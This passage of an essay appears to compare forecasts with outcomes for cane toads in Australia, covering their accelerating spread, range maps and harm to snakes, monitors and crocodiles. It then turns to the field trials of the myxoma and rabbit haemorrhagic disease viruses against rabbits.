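Suppose toads differ in how far they travel, and offspring tend to take after their parents. After each wet season, the toads farthest forward will mostly be those that moved a long way in a consistent direction. They can mate only with toads nearby, which are also fast movers. Some of their offspring will travel farther than either parent and form the next front. Biologists call this build-up of fast-moving individuals spatial sorting. It can happen even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones, because it depends on which toads are close enough to mate.

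Ordinary natural selection can also act at the front. Toads are few there and their population is growing rapidly, so those that breed faster contribute more to the next generation.

*Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips and colleagues, 2006) found that toads with longer legs moved faster and arrived first in new areas, and that toads near the invasion front had longer legs than those in long-established populations. DBCA similarly describes the pioneer toads in Western Australia as generally large, long-legged and mostly male, with breeding toads following six to twelve months later.

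Longer legs at the front do not prove that the toads had evolved, because a toad might grow larger or travel farther if it lives on warm, wet, uncrowded ground. In 2008, Urban and colleagues found that climate, terrain, roads and similar factors accounted for 73% of the variation in speed across their map, but location could account for almost all of the same variation. They therefore could not tell whether toads sped up in the Northern Territory because of the conditions there or because different toads had arrived.

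Raising the offspring of toads from different regions under the same captive conditions helps to separate these explanations. Differences that persist are probably inherited. *The thermal dependency of locomotor performance evolves rapidly within an invasive species* reports that such studies have confirmed that many differences between Australian populations are heritable, including differences in movement such as the tendency to travel in a straight line.

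*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) provides the broadest evidence on wild toads, combining 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads in French Guiana, Hawai'i and Australia. Average daily movement ranged from less than 10 metres at some sites in French Guiana and Hawai'i to more than 200 metres at the invasion front in tropical Australia. Toads moved farther each day at sites they had colonised more recently.

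Toads in French Guiana, part of the species' native range, were fairly sedentary, like those in the older Australian populations, so the front toads were the ones that had changed. The Australian data alone left open the possibility that front toads had kept their ancestors' habits while toads in the older populations had become more sedentary.

Shine and colleagues also infer from the comparison that the toads first stopped returning home and only later began to make longer journeys. Toads across the whole tropical north-west moved to a new shelter almost every night, but the distance they covered in a night kept increasing towards the invasion front. Giving up a shelter takes little more than a change in behaviour, and once toads stop going home, longer and straighter journeys carry them farther forward.

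Not all the sites fit the pattern. At a beach in French Guiana, toads that changed shelters moved about as far each time as toads near the Australian front. One explanation is that all cane toads can travel rapidly, but most do so only under certain conditions. On this view, the north-western toads came to travel rapidly on a regular basis.

### The southern front stayed slow

Spatial sorting does not always make a front accelerate. The southern front has had just as many decades to do so, but Shine and colleagues put its speed at less than 10 kilometres a year. *Modelling species distributions without using species distributions* (Kearney, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) gives a lower figure, about 1.1 kilometres a year. In eastern Australia, toads near the front move no farther each day than toads in older populations.

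Toads do change shelters more often near the southern front, which was the first step in the north-west. But cold nights seem to keep them from benefiting from longer journeys. Toads' body temperature depends on their surroundings, and they can hop only slowly in the cold. The southern front has also moved faster in unusually warm decades, as expected if cold were holding it back.

Both fronts began with descendants of the same 101 Hawaiian toads, so the founders alone gave forecasters no reason to expect such different speeds. Sorting may produce faster toads, but only across a long stretch of country where toads can move farther and benefit from doing so. Extending the southern trend to the north-west would have badly underestimated the toads' spread, and applying the north-western trend in the south would have wrongly predicted that they would reach Melbourne long ago.

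### Where the maps put the toads' limits

Other forecasters predicted where toads could live rather than when they would arrive. In 1947 Queensland officials thought the south of the state was too dry for toads to breed much. They were partly right about the interior, since arid country in the south-west did restrict the toads. But they were wrong about the coast, where toads spread through south-east Queensland and into New South Wales.

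Later scientists used two methods, which can give quite different maps. In climate matching, the researcher records the temperature, rainfall and other conditions where a species already lives, then looks for similar conditions elsewhere. E. van Beurden in 1981, R. W. Sutherst and colleagues in the mid-1990s, and Urban and colleagues in 2007 all used records of where toads occurred.

This method requires little knowledge of the animal's biology, but it can underestimate where a species could live because it relies on where the species has already lived. A competitor, a mountain range or a lack of ponds might keep toads out of a dry region in South America, but these obstacles might not exist in a dry region of Australia.

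The alternative is to model the animal's physiology. R. B. Floyd made a preliminary map this way in 1983, using the temperatures that tadpoles can tolerate. Kearney and colleagues developed the idea much further and drew their map without using any records of where toads lived.

Researchers measured how fast toads hopped over two metres at five temperatures. Speed rose from 0.3 kilometres an hour at 15°C to 2.2 at 30°C and then fell sharply. Extending the curve slightly suggested that a toad cannot hop when its body is below 13.7°C or above 37.4°C. The researchers then calculated, hour by hour, how warm a 150-gram toad would be at thousands of points across Australia. Evaporation from its wet skin could make its temperature differ from the air's by as much as 5 or 6 degrees. They also calculated whether a pond would hold water long enough, and stay within the right temperatures, for eggs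 and tadpoles to develop.

In the far north a toad could be active for 3,591 hours a year, or nearly every hour of every night. Farther south the total dropped to zero. There were few records of toads in places with less than 500 hours, and the southern edge of their range was already close to the region where the total was zero.

The maps differ most in the south. Urban's 2007 map and one of the earlier ones marked large parts of densely populated southern Australia as suitable for toads, whereas Kearney's calculations imply that much of it is too cold. Toads are still spreading, so the maps cannot be fully judged yet. The slow southern front fits Kearney's map well, but *Locomotor performance of cane toads differs between native-range and invasive populations* reports that toads have recently invaded cold mountain areas in the south-east. Peacock (2014) notes that toads have shown some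 flexibility in their cold tolerance, so a limit based on one set of measurements may change.

Forecasts for the hot, dry inland have already done worse. Urban and colleagues explain in *The cane toad's (Chaunus [Bufo] marinus) increasing ability to invade Australia* that models based on the native range's climate implied the invasion was nearly over. Toads instead moved into inland areas that Sutherst's analysis had rated as poor.

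Cane toads survived outside the climates of their native range partly by choosing where to spend the day. Tingley and Shine (2011), in *Desiccation Risk Drives the Spatial Ecology of an Invasive Anuran*, tracked 44 adults in one such area, at the edge of the semi-desert. The toads chose shelters that were cooler and damper than random spots nearby. A toad needs only a damp hole within reach of water, which a district's weather records don't show. Farmers had supplied the water by digging dams for cattle.

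Kearney's model also predicted that toads would spread 60 to 65 kilometres a year near the north-western front. This was within the observed range of 30 to 78, but the prediction depended on an estimate of the share of the night that toads spend moving. The model used 3.84%, the median for 89 radio-tracked toads from four populations across the invaded range. The middle half of those toads ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%. Because the predicted distance is proportional to this share, using that range would have given about 22 to 115 kilometres a year.

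The physiology and tracking data are therefore consistent with how the front moved. But some of the toads used for the estimate came from the front, so the agreement does not show that anyone could have forecast the speed before fast toads evolved.

### The plan to stop the toads before the Pilbara

Efforts to stop the north-western front have mostly failed. SBS's *Tactics to stop cane toad WA invasion fail* reported that the Western Australian government spent $7.8 million in five years before a review found no viable long-term method. Volunteers and rangers can catch toads at a small wetland or remove a satellite population before it spreads, but nobody has found a way to control toads over a whole landscape.

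The current plan relies on a dry coastal strip south of Broome, where the Great Sandy Desert meets the Indian Ocean between the Kimberley and the Pilbara, a large mining region. Toads can travel through such country in the wet season but need water to survive the months of heat that follow. Curtin University's *New study reveals devastating impact of cane toads approaching the Pilbara* explains that the only water available to them there is at cattle watering points, and that they would spread from dam to dam. Replacing the dams with tanks and troughs that toads cannot enter should leave them without water.

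Ben Phillips, the biologist who led the 2006 study of leg length, also leads this project. The proposed containment zone is 150 kilometres long, and AAP's *Cane toad break zone to stop notorious pest march in WA* put the number of artificial water points at 150 when the plan began in 2024. 6PR reported in November 2026 that the project had received final funding and approval.

The zone's builders may have little time, because the 2024 projection had toads reaching it by the wet season of 2027–28. If nobody stops them, the toads will invade the Pilbara by 2041, according to a forecast in Charles Darwin University's *Eradication would cost billions* (2026).

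Errors in the forecasts for Broome are a reason to treat these dates with caution. After a toad turned up there early, probably in a vehicle, the Broome Advertiser's *Cane toad discovered in Broome backyard years ahead of expert estimates* reported that officials had not expected the front until the 2025–26 wet season. After the floods at Derby, people feared that the front would reach Broome by 2025, but it was still 107 kilometres away in November 2026. The state government had said in July 2024 that toads were less than 150 kilometres from the town, so they had advanced less than 43 kilometres in two wet seasons. These forecasts overestimated the speed of the north-western front, which forecasters had underestimated for decades.

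BHP, a mining company that is helping to pay for the research, reports in *Getting the jump on cane toad invasion* (2025) that modelling gives the barrier a better than 99% chance of halting the toads. The central claim is plausible and much easier to test than a forecast of how fast toads will spread across a continent, because workers can put toads beside a new trough and see whether they reach the water.

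A chance of success as high as 99% also depends on workers finding and maintaining every usable water point, and on nobody carrying toads past the barrier. Vehicles have already carried toads much farther, to Perth and Adelaide. Unless the 99% accounts for such journeys, it is only the chance of stopping toads that arrive on foot. People would still have to find any toads that got across and remove them before they bred.

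### What a trial at Gordonvale could have measured

A careful trial in 1935 could have established much of the toad's physiology. Entomologists could have measured how fast toads hop at five temperatures with a short track, a thermometer and a stopwatch. They could also have kept eggs and tadpoles in water at different temperatures to see which temperatures killed them. Turning the results into a map like Kearney's would have been a huge amount of work by hand, but even a rough comparison with weather records would have shown that warm nights across the far north suited the toads.

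A trial of how far toads move would probably have been falsely reassuring. The toads at Meringa came from Hawai'i, where tracked toads still move very little. With ten-metre steps, the illustrative calculation gives an advance of 0.2 kilometres a year, but even the early east-coast front advanced 10 to 15 kilometres a year. Part of that early speed came from people releasing toads at many places along the coast, which a study of individual toads would not have measured. The entomologists also lacked the formula for the calculation, which Fisher published two years after the release.

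A much larger trial could have been misleading in the same way. People had released thousands of toads across all the major islands of Hawai'i, but those toads never developed the long daily journeys made by toads at the Australian front. Shine and colleagues suggest that Hawai'i had too little empty habitat, and that its porous volcanic soil made long trips risky because toads could not easily find moisture.

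The fast toads did not exist in 1935, so no test could have measured them. They evolved over many generations as toads spread through suitable country, and a trial could have produced them only by letting toads spread in much the same way. The tamarisk leaf beetle, which was tested in cages before its release in the United States, also evolved after it was released.

However, staff could probably have found out before the release that the toads could evolve to travel farther. Toads in the native range already make long journeys on some nights, and differences in movement are partly hereditary. Staff could have followed many toads through a wet season, bred from those that went farthest, and checked whether the offspring also travelled farther. A positive result would have warned them that the spread might speed up, though not when or by how much. Freeland and Martin lacked that information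 in 1985, even after several years of measurements of the real front.

Because nobody could take the toads back after release, the longest journeys would have been more useful for the decision than the average one. A toad that covers 200 metres every night in the same direction travels 73 kilometres in a year, which is close to the highest speeds that biologists later recorded in the north-west. If Queensland had used that figure as an upper limit, it would have seen that toads might cross the continent within a lifetime. The same figure would have overestimated the speed of the southern front by a factor of at least seven.

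## What laboratory tests predicted about harm to native animals

Whether toads poison native animals should be easier to test than how far they will spread. A researcher can give a snake a dose of toad toxin, or put a toad in its cage, and see the result within a day without releasing any toads. Queensland's entomologists ran no such tests, apart from caging toads with hens. Decades later, as toads crossed the Northern Territory and approached Western Australia, biologists tested dozens of native species this way and also counted wild animals before and after the toads arrived. The test results often did not match the counts.

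### How toads poison predators

A cane toad stores its poison in two large glands behind the eyes and in smaller ones on its back and limbs. According to *Variation in size and shape of toxin glands among cane toads*, the toad releases the poison when stressed, and a predator can also poison itself by biting into a gland.

The main toxins are bufadienolides, a group of steroids. *Defence mitigation by predators of chemically defended prey* explains that these steroids bind to a protein that pumps sodium and potassium ions across the cell membrane. The pump maintains the electrical differences that nerves and heart muscle need to work, so blocking it can stop the heart.

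Australia has no native toads, so most of its predators had not recently eaten them and never evolved resistance to their poison. Exceptions include the keelback, a frog-eating snake whose ancestors came from a region with toads. Few predatory birds seem to be harmed by eating toads either.

### The forecast for snakes

In *Assessing the potential impact of cane toads on Australian snakes*, Phillips, Brown and Shine (2003) used maps and diets to identify 49 snake species that ate frogs and lived where toads had spread or might spread. They gave toad toxin to ten of these species and measured how much more slowly the snakes swam afterwards. From this they estimated each species' LD50, the dose that would kill half the animals. They then compared the width of the snakes' heads with the size of toads to see whether a snake could swallow a fatal dose.

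Seven of the ten snake species tested could easily eat a fatal dose of toad toxin in a single meal. Keelbacks and slatey-grey snakes were up to 85 times as resistant as the other species. The swamp snake had little resistance, but its head was too small for it to swallow a large toad. The researchers concluded that toads threatened populations of about 30% of Australia's land snake species.

The forecast depended on several things the team had not measured. A snake that eats frogs might refuse toads, or seldom meet them. Toads might also kill many snakes without shrinking the population, if more of the remaining snakes survived as a result.

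The same three biologists later checked the forecast on a floodplain near Darwin. In *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads on tropical snakes*, Brown, Phillips and Shine (2011) used more than 3,600 night surveys of 12 species of snakes and lizards over eleven and a half years, starting before the toads arrived. Observers saw most species about as often after the invasion as before. Two snakes expected to be vulnerable, the death adder and the Children's python, became more common.

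Brown and colleagues suggested that toads had helped many snakes by poisoning the large monitor lizards that eat them. For most species, this benefit and random swings in the weather together outweighed any harm from toads. Brown and colleagues concluded that neither desk studies nor short field surveys could reliably identify which species an invasion would harm.

*Road transect surveys do not reveal any consistent effects* (Brown, Greenlees and colleagues, 2013) reported a similar result from 591 nights of surveys along three neighbouring roads over four wet seasons. Eight of 13 reptile species showed no significant change, and only the bluetongue skink declined on all three roads. Reptile numbers fell consistently on the busiest road, probably because of traffic, but researchers who had surveyed only that road could have blamed the toads.

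### Which snakes attack toads

The forecast may have failed because many frog-eating snakes leave toads alone. Pearson, Webb and colleagues tested this in *Behavioural responses of reptile predators to invasive cane toads in tropical Australia*, using reptiles caught just ahead of the invasion front between 2005 and 2009. They put a live toad, small enough to swallow, in each animal's enclosure for 24 hours and repeated this up to six times if the animal survived.

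Of 252 snakes, 147 attacked a toad and 57 died. Brown tree snakes and green tree snakes attacked about half the time but seldom swallowed the toad, which helps explain why they persist alongside toads. Slatey-grey snakes often ate toads and came to no harm, as the toxin tests had predicted.

These trials used captive animals, which may feed differently than they would in the wild, and tested only a few individuals of most species. The researchers also squeezed the poison out of some toads' main glands beforehand, so the death rates may be too low.

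A refusal to attack toads cannot explain the death adder's increase on the floodplain, because 51 of 74 adders in the trials attacked toads and 17 died. *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species* (Phillips, Greenlees and colleagues, 2010) combined laboratory trials with radio-tracking and found that toads killed 48% of the adders studied. Monitoring of that population indicated a decline of more than 89%, yet surveys at an adjacent site recorded a significant increase over the same period.

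Pearson and colleagues attribute the difference between the two sites to the loss of monitor lizards. That loss could explain why adders increased at one site, but it does not explain why the other population collapsed, since toads presumably killed monitors at both. A forecast for the whole species would have been wrong about one of the two sites.

An adder's resistance to the toxin also had little effect on whether it survived in the wild. Adders did much better if they were unwilling to attack toads, or were small with relatively small heads, and a toxicity test would not have measured either advantage.

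### Monitor lizards and freshwater crocodiles

The forecasts for monitors were much more accurate. In *Toxic tucker*, Smith and Phillips (2006) judged 85% of Australia's monitor species potentially at risk. In *Population-level declines in Australian predators caused by an invasive species*, Doody, Green and colleagues (2009) surveyed three monitor species every year from 2001 to 2007 at two northern sites. After toads arrived, yellow-spotted monitors declined by 83–96%, Mitchell's water monitors by 71–97% and Mertens' water monitors by 87–93%.

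In this case the cage trials matched the surveys. Of the 62 monitors that Pearson's team tested, 46 attacked a toad and 25 died, including 10 of the 11 Mitchell's water monitors. Radio-tracking of wild yellow-spotted monitors confirmed that toads were killing them. *Acute impacts of invasive toads on the population demography* attributed 32 of the 57 deaths with a clear cause to toads and the other 25 to pythons.

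High vulnerability in one large monitor species did not reliably predict high vulnerability in another. *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads (Rhinella marina)* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021) compared 45 sites that toads had occupied for different lengths of time or not yet reached. Yellow-spotted monitor populations had collapsed, with no sign of recovery at most sites, including some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years. Lace monitors on the east coast, which are similar in size and also have a broad diet, were largely unaffected.

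Yellow-spotted monitors hunt along the water's edge, where toads gather in the dry season, while lace monitors live in forests and often feed in trees. Lace monitors also have more to eat besides toads. Pettit's surveys recorded an average of 1.7 small mammals on the east coast and 0.14 in the tropics. But food cannot be the whole explanation, because yellow-spotted monitors were still abundant in parts of the north-west where toads had not arrived and small mammals were just as scarce.

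Freshwater crocodiles fared differently from place to place. Letnic, Webb and Shine (2008), in *Invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) cause mass mortality of freshwater crocodiles*, found many dead crocodiles along the Victoria River, in the semi-arid part of the Northern Territory, and population densities fell by as much as 77%. Doody's surveys had found no significant decline in the species, although some crocodiles had died with toads in their stomachs.

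Letnic and colleagues thought toads did more damage in dry country, where crocodiles have fewer kinds of prey and toads must come to the main river for water. By that reasoning, crocodiles farther west in the Kimberley should have been in serious danger. But Somaweera and Shine monitored the population at Lake Argyle and found little effect (*The (non) impact of invasive cane toads on freshwater crocodiles*).

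*Why does vulnerability to toxic invasive cane toads vary among populations* (2012) compared crocodiles from the Victoria River, Lake Argyle and the Daly River. All three populations encountered toads in the wild, tolerated similar amounts of toxin and responded to toads in similar ways. The researchers could not confidently explain why more crocodiles died in some places than others, but they suspected that crocodiles with plenty of other prey were less willing to attack an unfamiliar animal. A toxicity test would therefore have produced similar results for a river where many crocodiles died and a lake where few did.

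### Birds' nests and tadpoles

Froggatt also feared what toads would eat, and wrote in 1936 that "the eggs and nestlings of all our ground-nesting birds will be snapped up". In *How many of Australia's ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk*, Beckmann and Shine (2012) identified 80 species that nest on the ground within the toads' range and lay eggs small enough for a toad to swallow. They found only 12 reports, some from other countries, of toads eating birds or eggs or taking over nests, and judged the overall impact minimal.

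Froggatt was wrong about "all", but 12 reports are weak evidence of safety because hardly anyone has watched nests at night. The one detailed published study found serious harm to rainbow bee-eaters, which nest in burrows. Toads ruined a third of their nesting attempts, and an average of 0.8 young left each nest where toads were present, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. Burrows attract toads looking for shelter, so bee-eaters may be unusually exposed.

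Native tadpoles can also die from eating toads at a much earlier stage of the toads' lives. *Mass mortality of native anuran tadpoles in tropical Australia*, by Crossland, Brown and colleagues, reported mass deaths of native tadpoles on the Adelaide River floodplain and noted that earlier work had virtually ignored poisoning among native frogs. These deaths did not necessarily reduce frog numbers. In *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey on a tropical floodplain, none of the main species studied was less common at the end than at the beginning.

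### Effects that a toxicity test leaves out

By killing monitors, toads helped the animals that monitors eat. At Doody's sites, a small dragon lizard that yellow-spotted monitors prey on increased by 23–26%. *Invasive toads shift predator-prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* describes one such benefit that researchers had predicted. As water monitors declined by nearly half over five years, the share of crimson finch nests that produced young rose from 55% to 81%. But in *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community*, Doody, Rhind and colleagues call some other increases unexpected, so knowing who eats whom was not always enough to predict which animals would benefit.

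Some predators learn to avoid toads if the first encounter makes them ill without killing them. *Hatchling Australian freshwater crocodiles rapidly learn to avoid toxic invasive cane toads*, by Somaweera, Webb and colleagues, demonstrated this in young crocodiles. *Encounters between freshwater crocodiles and invasive cane toads* reports that crocodiles at Lake Argyle often tear off a toad's leg, which contains enough toxin to cause nausea but not death.

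Conservationists have tried to teach the same lesson deliberately. *Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (2024) describes a trial in four gorge systems in north-western Australia. Researchers replaced the toxin in 2,395 toad carcasses with a chemical that causes nausea, then put the carcasses out for crocodiles to eat.

In his 2004 thesis, *Evolution and impact of invasive species*, Phillips found that red-bellied black snakes new to toads neither learned to avoid toxic prey nor became more resistant after several small doses of toxin. Yet snakes from areas with toads were much less inclined to eat them and slightly more resistant to the toxin. Because individual snakes had not acquired these traits when tested, Phillips concluded that the populations had evolved. Toads were also smaller and less toxic in areas they had occupied longer, so he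 expected the harm to many snakes to diminish.

Evolution does not guarantee a recovery, as the yellow-spotted monitors show. The Victoria River crocodiles also seem to have adapted incompletely. *Imperfect adaptation by freshwater crocodiles to the invasion of a toxic prey* (2024) followed them for up to 14 years after toads arrived.

### Were the forecasts as bad as Shine and Phillips say?

Shine and Phillips wrote in 2014 that scientists had done "an abysmal job" of predicting the toad's future in Australia. They were partly criticizing themselves, since both had worked on the snake forecast. Their verdict is fair for the predictions of how fast the toads would spread and of what would happen to most of the snakes on the Darwin floodplain, but too harsh for the predictions of harm as a whole.

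Many of the errors were false alarms. Forecasters overestimated the danger to many snakes, the Lake Argyle crocodiles, most ground-nesting birds and probably dragon lizards. Smith and Phillips had flagged 59% of dragon species, but only four of the 23 dragons in Pearson's trials attacked a toad, and one died. Most of these forecasts started from a list of animals that toads could harm and did not estimate how many would die or whether the survivors could replace them.

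Some evidence was also falsely reassuring, usually because it came from the wrong animals or too few places. Officials relied on the hen test. Before 2003, quantitative studies generally reported minimal impacts, but they had covered only aquatic predators and non-predators. Because monitors still lived in places that toads had occupied for decades, some biologists later inferred that monitor populations recovered. Pettit's wider survey found that most yellow-spotted monitor populations had not.

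Biologists correctly predicted that monitors would be highly vulnerable, that slatey-grey snakes would be resistant, and that finches would benefit. A cautiously hopeful forecast for snakes was also fairly accurate. *Toxicity of a tropical Australian frog*, published years before the 2003 study, reported that a common native frog could kill most of the snakes tested, and that most snakes in the wild did not eat it. The paper suggested that snakes could already judge which frogs were dangerous and might therefore cope with toads better than people supposed.

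A crude test would have been useful for the 1935 decision even if it exaggerated the danger to some species. If the Bureau had offered toads to ten monitors, and the monitors had died at the rate seen in Pearson's trials, about 40%, the chance of all ten surviving would have been less than 1% (0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006). The Bureau could not have predicted from one or more deaths how far wild populations would fall, but the toad's supporters could no longer have said that there was no evidence it would do harm.

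## Two rabbit viruses tested on an Australian island

Queensland released the toad without a field trial. Scientists did test two viruses in the field, partly on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia, and Australia later used both against European rabbits. The first, myxoma virus, spread so poorly in trials between 1937 and 1950 that it looked almost useless, but it then spread across south-eastern Australia in one summer. The second escaped from the island in 1995 while scientists were still testing it.

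### Myxoma virus in dry country

Myxoma virus comes from South America, where it usually causes only a skin tumour in the local forest rabbit. Mosquitoes and other biting insects carry it between rabbits on their mouthparts. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which swells the head and eyelids. According to Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the strain Australia released killed up to 99.8% of the rabbits it infected.

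In September 1937 a newspaper report, *Death to Rabbits*, described a plan by Lionel Bull, who headed animal health research at the national science agency. He would drop the virus into the eyes of about thirty rabbits and free them in an enclosure on the island. He expected sneezes, coughs and discharge to spread the disease, and all the rabbits to be dead in less than three months. He released the first infected animals that November, according to CSIROpedia's *Myxomatosis to control rabbits* (2011).

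The disease was as deadly as Bull expected but spread far less. Myers's *Studies in the Epidemiology of Infectious Myxomatosis of Rabbits* summarises the several experiments that Bull and his colleague Bill Mules ran up to 1941 in netted enclosures of 90 acres (36 hectares). The virus spread effectively between warrens in only one experiment, where the rabbits carried stickfast fleas. In 1942 and 1943 Bull and Mules tested the virus on unfenced rabbits in semi-arid sheep country. Where fleas were common and predators few, it wiped out or greatly reduced the colonies they infected, but they found no evidence that it spread naturally to other warrens.

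In 1944 Bull and Mules concluded that myxomatosis could not control rabbits "under most natural conditions in Australia with any promise of success". They thought it might work temporarily under special conditions, including abundant insect carriers and no predators. They had already shown that several Australian mosquito species could transmit the virus, but had run their field trials in dry country, where mosquitoes were presumably scarce.

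The exception mattered more than the conclusion, but people soon forgot it. In 1949 an article quoted Francis Ratcliffe, head of the agency's new wildlife section, as saying that myxomatosis had failed because it needed very close contact between rabbits. That accurately described most of the trials but left out the insects.

### The Murray Valley trials of 1950

Rabbits had multiplied during the Second World War, while many of the farmers who trapped and poisoned them were away. Jean Macnamara, a polio specialist who had promoted the virus since 1934, campaigned for another attempt, and Ratcliffe agreed to one. His team chose the well-watered Murray Valley, partly because research had suggested that mosquitoes kept the disease going in Brazil.

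The first site was an irrigated dairy farm at Gunbower. Soon after the infection took hold in May 1950, staff counted 77 diseased rabbits in a population of about 4,000. By the end of July they had not seen a sick one for weeks. They then tried four more properties, all within 65 kilometres of Albury.

Myers describes the most detailed experiment, on an old gold-mine dump at Rutherglen where about 900 rabbits lived. On 27 October staff injected 66 of them with the virus. When these rabbits fell ill, staff kept driving the colony underground by day so that the sick and the healthy would mix. The 66 rabbits infected about 35 others, and the next three rounds of infection produced 16, 12 and eight cases. On average, each case led to about 0.6 new ones.

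An outbreak with a ratio below 1 shrinks with each generation of infections, even if healthy rabbits are plentiful. With a ratio of 0.6, the 66 injected rabbits would eventually cause about 99 further cases (66 × 0.6/0.4), whether the population was 900 or nine million. The rabbit population at Rutherglen rose from 700 to 1,000 in 14 weeks, even though naturally caught myxomatosis killed about 70.

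But Rutherglen, where the ratio was measured, had very few suitable mosquitoes. If insects had added just half a case to the 0.6 from contact, the ratio would have been 1.1 and the outbreak would have grown. Each generation of cases took eight or nine days to produce the next, so there were about seven generations in two months. Over that time, 100 cases would shrink to about three at a ratio of 0.6 and grow to 12,800 at a ratio of 2.

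The five trials that Myers reports agreed with one another, which must have made the result look secure. However, they all began in spring, and none was on the river flats. His team had identified the flats as one of the district's four main rabbit habitats but left them out because the river was about to flood. The agreement between the trials therefore added little confidence about what would happen on the flats or in trials begun in other seasons.

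At Balldale, one of the four properties, day-biting mosquitoes swarmed from August to October without starting an epidemic. They later proved to be poor carriers of the virus. An observer who recorded only whether mosquitoes were present could easily have concluded, wrongly, that mosquitoes played no part in spreading it.

### Mosquitoes in a wet summer

In early December the disease seemed to have died out everywhere except Rutherglen, where it was fading. A few days later the owner of the Balldale property telephoned to say his men had seen many sick rabbits while fumigating burrows. By the time investigators arrived, the men had finished fumigating, which destroyed the evidence. Sick rabbits soon appeared on the Murray River flats, 13 kilometres to the south. Within three months, according to a later paper in the same series, people had recognised cases across more than 600,000 square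 miles (1.6 million square kilometres).

Heavy rain in 1950 had filled the rivers and swamps. The Murray's flood peaked on 31 October, and as the current slackened, weedy lagoons formed on the flats. Two night-biting mosquitoes, *Culex annulirostris* and *Anopheles annulipes*, bred there in huge numbers. Myers found that both the mosquitoes and the disease were much scarcer a few hundred yards away from the flats. Sick rabbits were too lethargic to brush the insects off, so about ten fed on each at a time, compared with three on a healthy rabbit. Mosquito activity and all signs of the disease stopped when the evenings cooled in April.

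Staff also ground up 168 mosquitoes from the river and injected some of the liquid into a laboratory rabbit, which developed myxomatosis. They left three more laboratory rabbits out to be bitten for a few hours each evening for two weeks, and two caught the disease. The match in place and season could have arisen because damp ground suited the virus for some other reason, but these results, together with Bull and Mules's earlier tests, make a strong case that mosquitoes were what the spring trials had lacked.

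The 1950 trials unintentionally became the release. The virus spread from the test rabbits, and little could have contained it at the sites. Burrows ran under the fence at Rutherglen, and staff often saw three unusually coloured rabbits come and go. Few people complained, because the agency wanted the virus to spread. But if the virus had turned out to be harmful, it would have been dangerous to relax when it seemed to disappear in November.

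### How the virus and the rabbits changed

The early epidemics cut rabbit numbers by more than 90%, according to *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights*. Within two years, the virologist Frank Fenner found that the virus had produced many variants, most of them milder, and that rabbits were evolving resistance.

A virus that kills quickly leaves mosquitoes less time to pick it up. Kerr and colleagues describe a scale that Fenner and his co-workers used to grade strains by how many laboratory rabbits they killed and how quickly. The original strain killed nearly all of them, usually within 13 days. Strains that killed 90 to 95% took 17 to 22 days. If a rabbit becomes highly infectious on about the eighth day and stays so until it dies, the original strain has about five days to spread and the slightly milder strains have nine to 14. Mosquitoes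 could therefore carry the milder strains to two or three times as many rabbits.

Very mild strains spread poorly too, because the rabbit's immune system controlled them before they built up in the skin. In laboratory rabbits, mosquitoes were best at passing on strains that killed 50 to 70%. But for about thirty years, the most common strains in the wild would have killed 70 to 95% of laboratory rabbits. Kerr and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that wild rabbits had become more resistant, so a virus had to be more virulent to stay in their skin for as long.

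At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers measured this resistance directly. After successive yearly epidemics, they collected rabbits that had no immunity from earlier infection and infected them all with the same strain in a laboratory. The share that died fell from 90% to 26% over seven epidemics. A drop in the death rate from 99% to 90% meant ten times as many survivors, which Fenner explained was enough for selection to work on.

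Cooke (2024), in *Problems with Fenner and Marshall's method of estimating myxoma virus virulence*, argues that the virus weakened at first but then became more virulent again, keeping pace with the rabbits' growing resistance. For decades, people had described the virus as growing milder. *Deliberate introduction of the European rabbit, Oryctolagus cuniculus, into Australia* (2010) reports that most viruses collected from wild rabbits early this century were more virulent than the one released in 1950.

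The pre-release trials could hardly have revealed any of this, because they were too short and involved too few rabbits. Scientists did have warning, though, that milder strains could arise. Fenner, Marshall and Woodroofe recall in the first paper of the series that includes Myers's that by 1937 laboratories had accidentally produced two mutants of the virus, one of which killed only ten of 30 rabbits and the other about 15%. Nobody could tell from those mutants which strain would become most common among millions of rabbits and mosquitoes. The strains competed on that scale only after release, just as the spatial sorting that produced faster toads happened only after the toads were released. Once the virus was loose, Ratcliffe and Fenner did predict that its effect would gradually decline, and by 1995 Australia again had an estimated 300 million rabbits.

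### The quarantined trial of a second virus

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease first appeared in China in 1984. The virus destroys the liver and kills most adult rabbits within three days. After it struck wild rabbits in the arid south-east of Spain in 1988, Australian and New Zealand officials began to consider using it to control rabbits in their own countries. *Rabbit haemorrhagic disease and the biological control of wild rabbits* (Cooke and Fenner, 2002) is the main account of what followed.

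Scientists brought a Czech strain into a high-security laboratory at Geelong in 1991 and spent several years testing it there. All the governments involved then agreed to a field trial on Wardang Island to find out whether the virus would spread among wild rabbits in natural warrens, how humanely and how often it killed, whether the season affected its spread, and how long it persisted.

Workers built an electrified fence around 50 hectares, and staff kept a strip 300 metres wide outside it free of rabbits. The fenced area contained ten one-hectare sites, each enclosed by two more rabbit-proof fences. Staff changed their clothes and boots when they moved between zones. They treated rabbits and burrows with insecticide, killed mosquito larvae in the swamps and set baited traps for flies. Every rabbit wore a radio collar so that staff could find it if it died underground and remove it through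 a narrow hole. They removed every carcass within a day of confirming the death.

The tests began in March 1995. In each test, staff put ten rabbits on a site, infected two by injection, watched for three weeks and then killed the survivors. Infected rabbits died after about 42 hours, usually in their burrows. In one test the virus quickly killed seven of the other eight rabbits, and in others it did not spread. Overall, the 14 injected rabbits led to only 13 further infections.

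That ratio, about 0.9, again suggested a virus that would struggle to sustain an epidemic. But the precautions had helped keep the ratio low, because staff had killed insects and removed the carcasses that flies would have fed on. Cooke and Fenner therefore conclude only that the virus spread rather poorly when its only route was contact with infected rabbits or brief contact with dead ones. Mungomery's predator-proof toad pen had a similar flaw.

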